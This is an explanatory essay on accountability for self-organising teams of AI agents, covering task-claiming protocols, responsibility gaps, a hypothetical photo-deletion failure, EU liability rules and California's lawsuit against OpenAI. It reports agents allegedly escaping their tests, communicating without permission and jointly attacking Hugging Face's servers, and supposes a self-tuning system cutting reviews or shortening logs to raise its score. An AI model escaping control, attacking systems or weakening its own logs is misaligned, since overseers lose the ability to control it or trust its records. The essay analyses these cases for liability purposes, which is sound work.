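Dochkina proposes that people should have more control over why the team acts and the system more control over how. An error in the mission would affect everything else. The proposal is untested, and Dochkina calls it a theoretical model.

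The third level could help investigators, because a system that regularly compared versions of its protocol would produce the many runs needed to detect a failure the protocol caused. But changes to the protocol matter, since it strongly affected quality in Dochkina's experiments. A system that tuned itself for speed might cut reviews or shorten its logs, since neither change would lower its score in the short run. People could therefore reserve the right to approve any change that affects the record. Each run's record would need to include the version of the protocol in use.

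### Does the record explain anything?

A record of claims, like an auction log, shows who took a task but usually not why the work went wrong.

An investigator can use LATTE's history to find which part of the trace to read, such as B's review in rounds 12 and 13. The history also helps establish what information B had at the time, since a LATTE worker receives the description of its own task, the tasks directly before it and a limited number of recent messages. Chen and colleagues found that many failures could not be attributed reliably because inputs of this kind were missing.

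DeLM's record contains more explanation. Agents add their findings and failed approaches to a shared log, with supporting evidence. Nobody can edit an entry, so an agent that finds a mistake has to describe it in a new entry. But the software never writes findings for the agents, so errors that no agent noticed go unrecorded.

Mieczkowski and colleagues present LATTE's graph as a way to audit a team, but they did not test whether it helps anyone find the cause of a failure. Researchers could test this by giving investigators the same failed runs with and without the graph's history.

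### Does a lead restore a central point of failure?

Tomašev and colleagues object that a team with a central delegator can fail if that agent fails. LATTE reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the lead crashed after planning, the workers could still claim, complete and discover tasks, but none of them could release a stalled task or call for a review. A lead with poor judgement could do more harm than one that crashed, because it might close an unfinished task, and the graph would then show that task as done.

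Mieczkowski and colleagues report no trials with a faulty or missing lead. Dochkina removed "hub" agents from teams of 32 and found that quality recovered within one iteration. But every agent in those teams was linked to every other, so the hubs were no more central than the rest.

DeLM has no lead agent. The first agent to start reserves part of the job and lists other tasks for its peers. If it ends before doing so, the next running agent takes over. The task list and the log are still centralized, but ordinary software runs them. Such software usually fails by stopping, which is easier to notice than a bad decision, and engineers can keep a backup.

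Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Two DeLM agents averaged 93.3% accuracy in 65 minutes, while a single agent in Claude Code averaged 81.7% in 131 minutes. Letting the Claude Code agent direct helpers lowered its accuracy slightly, to 80.0%. These figures are rough because they cover only ten tasks, but they suggest that a team can have named task owners and a permanent log without a lead agent.

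DeLM's approach repeats some work because each agent assembles and submits a complete solution, so somebody still has to choose which one to use. When Mao and colleagues increased the team from two agents to four, accuracy fell by three to four points. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining more parts from other agents and to defects in shared work that could spread to several submissions.

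## Who answers for what a self-organising team does?

A task record can show that no agent took on a safety check, but who owes the customer an explanation or compensation depends on the duties that people and companies had before the team started work.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, killing almost 200 people. The crewman who was supposed to close the doors was asleep, and nobody else made sure they were closed. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet no one bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster, as List recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

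When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it, and the blame each person deserves may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials.

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from the study of machines. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. List uses a more general definition, adapted from Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap when three things are true:

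- Something that can act, but cannot bear responsibility, causes a harm.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for the harm.
- A normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

List accepts that such gaps in responsibility are possible but doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the maker or operator. The evidence on forecasting supports this doubt, because people can guard against a likely kind of failure without knowing who will cause it. For example, a ferry company can fit a warning light for open doors without predicting which sailor will oversleep and leave them open.

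### Do self-chosen roles create a new gap?

If a manager assigns the tasks and nobody does the safety check, either an agent neglected its assignment or the manager left the check out of the plan. If agents choose their own tasks, there may be no neglected assignment or faulty plan to blame.

But somebody decided to let the agents choose their own roles. In List's account, people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they knowingly operate it, authorise it (for example as its owner or regulator), or design it. When agents choose their own roles, the operator makes fewer decisions, but the owner and the designer still make theirs. The owner could have insisted on a check before any release, and the designer could have written software that prevents a job from finishing while a check is unclaimed. In most cases, then, self-chosen roles make an existing duty harder to see but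 do not create a new gap in responsibility.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral rules. A company that blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour" seems to explain the failure without naming anyone, even though people chose the system's permissions, training and use.

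There can still be a gap in accountability if everyone involved took proper care and the team caused harm anyway, perhaps through a kind of interaction that no test had revealed. An unclaimed safety check is a poor example of this because it is a known weakness of such teams. The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because the scale of the agents' cooperation was much less predictable.

### One failure and three companies

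It hardly matters which of these roles carries the responsibility when one company owns the agents, designs the protocol and runs the team, as OpenAI did in July. It matters more when several companies contribute to a team.

Suppose a company called Alder sells an assistant that removes duplicates from family photo collections. Three agents do the work. Alder owns A and B and rents C from another company, Birch. The agents choose tasks from a shared list, which runs on software from a third company, Cedar. One task is a safety check, in which an agent compares the photos marked for deletion with those that will remain. One day no agent claims the check, and the team deletes 2,000 photos that had no duplicates.

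| Who should answer? | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| The deployer | Alder pays for everything |
| The designer of the protocol | Cedar pays, because its software allowed the deletion without the check |
| Everyone, according to causal contribution | Alder and Birch share the cost, and perhaps Cedar too |
| The team itself | A, B and C are liable as a group, but the group owns nothing |

### The company that runs the team

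Alder chose to use the agents, profits from them and can stop them. It could also have added its own final check. The customer bought the service from Alder and may never have heard of Birch or Cedar, so it seems unfair to make the customer find out which of them went wrong.

The law can hold Alder liable in two main ways. Under fault-based liability, the customer has to show that Alder failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, Alder pays even if it was careful. List suggests strict liability for AI systems that cannot be responsible agents, and compares it with the rules for the food industry. Strict liability would give owners a reason to make their systems safe and to insure against the remaining risk.

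The choice between these rules can affect whether Alder pays for precautions. Suppose a wrongful deletion costs a customer $1,000 and happens in 2% of jobs, for an average loss of $20 per job. A check costing $5 per job would prevent half of these losses, saving $10. Under strict liability, Alder would gain by paying for the check. Under a fault-based rule, customers might be able to prove carelessness in only one case out of ten, because they can't see inside the team. Alder would then expect to pay $2 per job without the check and $1 with it, so the $5 check would save it only $1.

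Another possibility is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An anonymous reviewer of List's paper suggested applying it to AI. A company that uses an agent for its own purposes would be liable if the agent acted in an objectively unreasonable way, even if the agent had no moral understanding. This would work well for agents A and B. It is less clear for C, which serves Alder's customers but also earns money for Birch.

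The main objection is that Alder might have to pay for faults it could neither see nor correct, such as a defect in Birch's model. Alder can reduce this problem by choosing its suppliers carefully and asking them in advance to share the cost. The rule is harder to apply when there is no obvious deployer. If agents with twenty owners meet on an open message board and start a project together, none of the owners has chosen to run that team.

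### The designer of the protocol

Cedar could prevent the failure for all its customers by changing its software so that no team can delete anything until an agent has finished the check. It is also better placed to discover the problem, because it could see the same pattern in a thousand teams, whereas Alder might see one bad deletion and attribute it to bad luck.

Experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues give this answer some support. Teams whose agents claimed their own tasks failed far more tests than teams with preassigned tasks, although both ran the same models. If the rules for dividing tasks can make that much difference, it seems reasonable that the person who wrote them should sometimes have to answer for the results.

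However, Cedar may have written a general tool without knowing that anyone would use it to delete photos. It might even have offered a setting that makes checks required, which Alder switched off. In that case, Alder seems more responsible than Cedar.

Some rules also have no human designer. The agents on OpenAI's message board invented their own customs for holds and vetoes, and Dochkina proposes letting systems adjust their own protocols. Someone still decides to let a system write its own rules, usually the deployer, so it becomes hard to separate the designer's responsibility from the deployer's.

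### A share for each contributor

Dividing responsibility by causal contribution gives each company a reason to improve its own part. If Alder pays for everything, Birch gains little by building an agent that notices unclaimed checks. Dividing responsibility this way also seems fairer than making one company pay for mistakes that several made together.

The measures described earlier can quantify this idea, but the results depend on who is counted. If the missed check is the only cause considered, any of the three agents could have prevented the loss, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Alder owns two of them and would pay two-thirds of the loss. With much the same conduct, it would pay half if it had combined A and B into one agent, and nine-tenths if it had used nine agents.

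Counting companies instead of agents avoids this problem, but a court would still have to decide whether to count Cedar. If it does, each company pays a third; otherwise Alder and Birch pay half each.

Real failures usually have more causes than one missed check, so somebody would have to trace them. In the tests of automated attribution, even the best methods often named the wrong agent. An error that moves blame between two of Alder's agents doesn't affect who pays, but if it moves blame from A to C, Birch receives Alder's bill. If each company owes only its own share, the customer also risks losing Birch's share if Birch goes bankrupt.

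### The team as a group agent

List's theory offers a more radical answer, which is to treat the team itself as responsible. An agent, in List's sense, must meet three conditions:

- **Representation.** It has internal states that represent how things are.
- **Goals.** It has internal states that represent how it would like things to be.
- **Action.** It can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its picture of the world.

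Some groups meet these conditions. A company can have a view of its market, a goal of raising its profits and the means to pursue it. List argues that companies really are agents, on the grounds that social scientists cannot explain their behaviour well without treating them as such. In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, he points out that a crowd flowing through a public space is not an agent, even if it moves in patterns that nobody planned. Workers on strike do not form a group agent merely by acting together either.

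The photo team could meet the conditions. Its task list represents the state of the work, its job gives it a goal, and it can change files. It is less clear whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face could meet them. They shared a board and had projects that lasted for days, but each also had its own test to pass and its own reasons for joining, and in that respect they were more like workers on strike than a company.

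The best argument for holding a group responsible is that it may do something that none of its members favoured. Suppose that the photo team may delete a file only if it is a duplicate, a backup exists and the customer has agreed. The agents vote on each condition:

| | Duplicate? | Backup? | Customer agreed? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
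| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The team deletes the file even though every agent believes it should be kept, so an investigator would find no agent that wanted the deletion. List (2019) concludes in *Group Responsibility* that the responsibility of a suitably organised group cannot be reduced to that of its members.

Corporations are the model for this approach. When no employee or manager can be held liable for a harm, the corporation often can be, and it can be made to pay. List thinks that holding the company responsible might have avoided the gap in the ferry case. List also describes corporations as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware consists of people.

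A group that counts as an agent is responsible only if it can also judge right from wrong and act on those judgments, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. A well-run corporation can meet these conditions through compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge its decisions by giving reasons. List did not claim in 2021 that any AI system met this standard. Language-model agents can now discuss ethics at length, but a team also needs a procedure that lets an objection change what it does. In July a few agents objected to the attack, but hundreds of others carried on.

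It's also unclear how anyone could punish a team. In the interview, List points out that a court can take away a corporation's assets and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. The photo team owns nothing, and a penalty won't make its agents more careful if they don't remember it.

List's 2021 proposal is meant to avoid this difficulty. Regulators would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were fit to be held responsible or legal representatives took on full responsibility for them. Assets, guarantees or insurance might have to back this up. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too demanding, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also objects that a transfer of liability can fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to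 hold the group responsible. A contract naming Alder as the payer can't supply that reason.

Giving the team its own legal status could protect its owner more than the people it harms. Alder might register the photo team as a separate legal person and give it $1,000. If the team then destroyed photos worth $50,000 to the people who owned them, those people could recover only $1,000, and Alder could keep the profits from earlier jobs. A law could require insurance for the full $50,000, but if Alder paid the premiums, the result would be much the same as making Alder liable as the deployer.

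Lawmakers have considered such ideas. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Franklin says in the interview that Argentina's government is considering legal status for corporations run by AI. List supports limited legal personhood under certain conditions, but insists that nobody should escape liability because "the algorithm did it".

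### The EU's product liability rules

The EU has chosen something close to the deployer's answer for products that harm consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The text published by the Council of the EU defines products to include software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

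Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The second factor is useful when agents from different companies work together.

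The photo customer would have a strong claim against Alder. The directive covers the destruction of private data, and Alder counts as the manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own name. The customer doesn't have to show which agent should have done the check.

Birch and Cedar could also be liable as makers of components, but only if their component was defective and made the whole product defective. An agent that left a task to others isn't necessarily defective. Birch could escape liability by proving that the fault lay in how Alder designed the team. If more than one company is liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them, which is called joint and several liability. The customer may therefore still recover the whole loss if one company goes bankrupt.

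The directive also makes it easier for a customer to bring a claim without understanding how the team works. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order Alder to disclose relevant evidence, such as the team's trace. The court presumes that the product was defective if Alder refuses, or if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Alder can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

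A company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. This might protect Alder against a new kind of failure among agents, but probably not against a check that no agent claims, a problem researchers have known about for some time. Alder also can't usually avoid liability by arguing that the fault appeared after the sale if it came from software or missing updates under Alder's control.

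The directive leaves out many losses that a self-organising team could cause. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. A company whose release failed because the parser crashed would have to rely on its contract or other national law. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive either, even if it had been in force in July. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

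Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive it, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers, while the centre-right thought the EU's AI Act was enough.

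### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, gives companies duties before anyone has been harmed. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, providers must assess risks, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs.

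A company can breach these duties without any agent making a mistake. If nobody oversees a team of agents that screens job applicants, the deployer has breached its duty even if every applicant was treated fairly. But the Act does not provide compensation for people harmed by a system, so it cannot replace liability rules.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, together with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems will come later, with new start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

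The delay could also affect claims for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the injured person suffered. Until the high-risk duties apply, an injured person probably can't rely on this presumption by showing that a product breaches them.

It may also be hard to decide who a team's provider is. If Alder combines its own agents with Birch's and sells the result, Alder is the natural candidate. If agents from different companies form a team by themselves, no company has supplied that team, although each may still have duties for its own agent. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents.

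### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack and the company's wider conduct. The state still has to prove the allegations in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects talk of "rogue" AI. The complaint treats the agents' actions as the company's own, referring to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

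The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. The state has to prove facts about OpenAI, such as what the company knew, what it told the public and how it ran its tests. Neither claim requires the state to identify the agent that found the way into Hugging Face's servers, or to settle whether its discovery would have mattered without the other agents.

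The case is still difficult. Earlier warnings may show that OpenAI should have expected agents to communicate without permission and break out of their tests. It is harder to show that anyone should have expected so many of them to join one attack, though the state may not need to prove this, because a company can be careless without knowing how much harm will follow.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

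California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up related profits. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement to each user as a violation. The orders could matter more than the penalties because they could change how OpenAI tests its agents.

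Other cases make similar or broader claims. Four days earlier, four organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law, asking for court orders. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also begins with the July attack. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. It claims both negligence, which requires fault, and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

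### When does the law need a culprit?

Most of these rules can be applied without tracing a failure to one agent, but they do require other kinds of proof:

| Rule or claim | What has to be proved | Must the failure be traced to one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that caused damage, with the help of presumptions | No |
| EU AI Act | A company's failure to carry out a duty | No |
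| California's claims against OpenAI | Unlawful or misleading practices, or a public nuisance | No |
| Negligence | A careless decision by a person or company that caused harm | Not always, but the careless decision must be identified |
| Vicarious liability for AI, as List's reviewer suggested | Unreasonable conduct by an agent working for the company | Not if one company owns all the agents; otherwise at least to the right company |
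| Shares based on causal contribution | How much each participant contributed | Each agent's or company's part must be traced, even if there is no single culprit |

Some parties may still need tracing under strict liability. Once Alder has paid the photo customer, it may want to recover part of the money from Birch or Cedar. Somebody then has to work out what each contributed, which makes Alder's records important. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a system's internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

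The companies could also avoid the argument by agreeing on shares before the team starts work. Alder might accept 60% of any loss, Birch 20% and Cedar 20%, whichever agent is at fault. Such a contract is easy to apply but weakens each supplier's reason to take care, since Birch would pay the same 20% for C's mistakes as for A's. Under the directive, if Cedar was a small enterprise when it supplied the software, Alder can instead agree by contract not to recover anything from it. Alder will then bear Cedar's share even if Alder can prove from a log that Cedar's software caused the loss.
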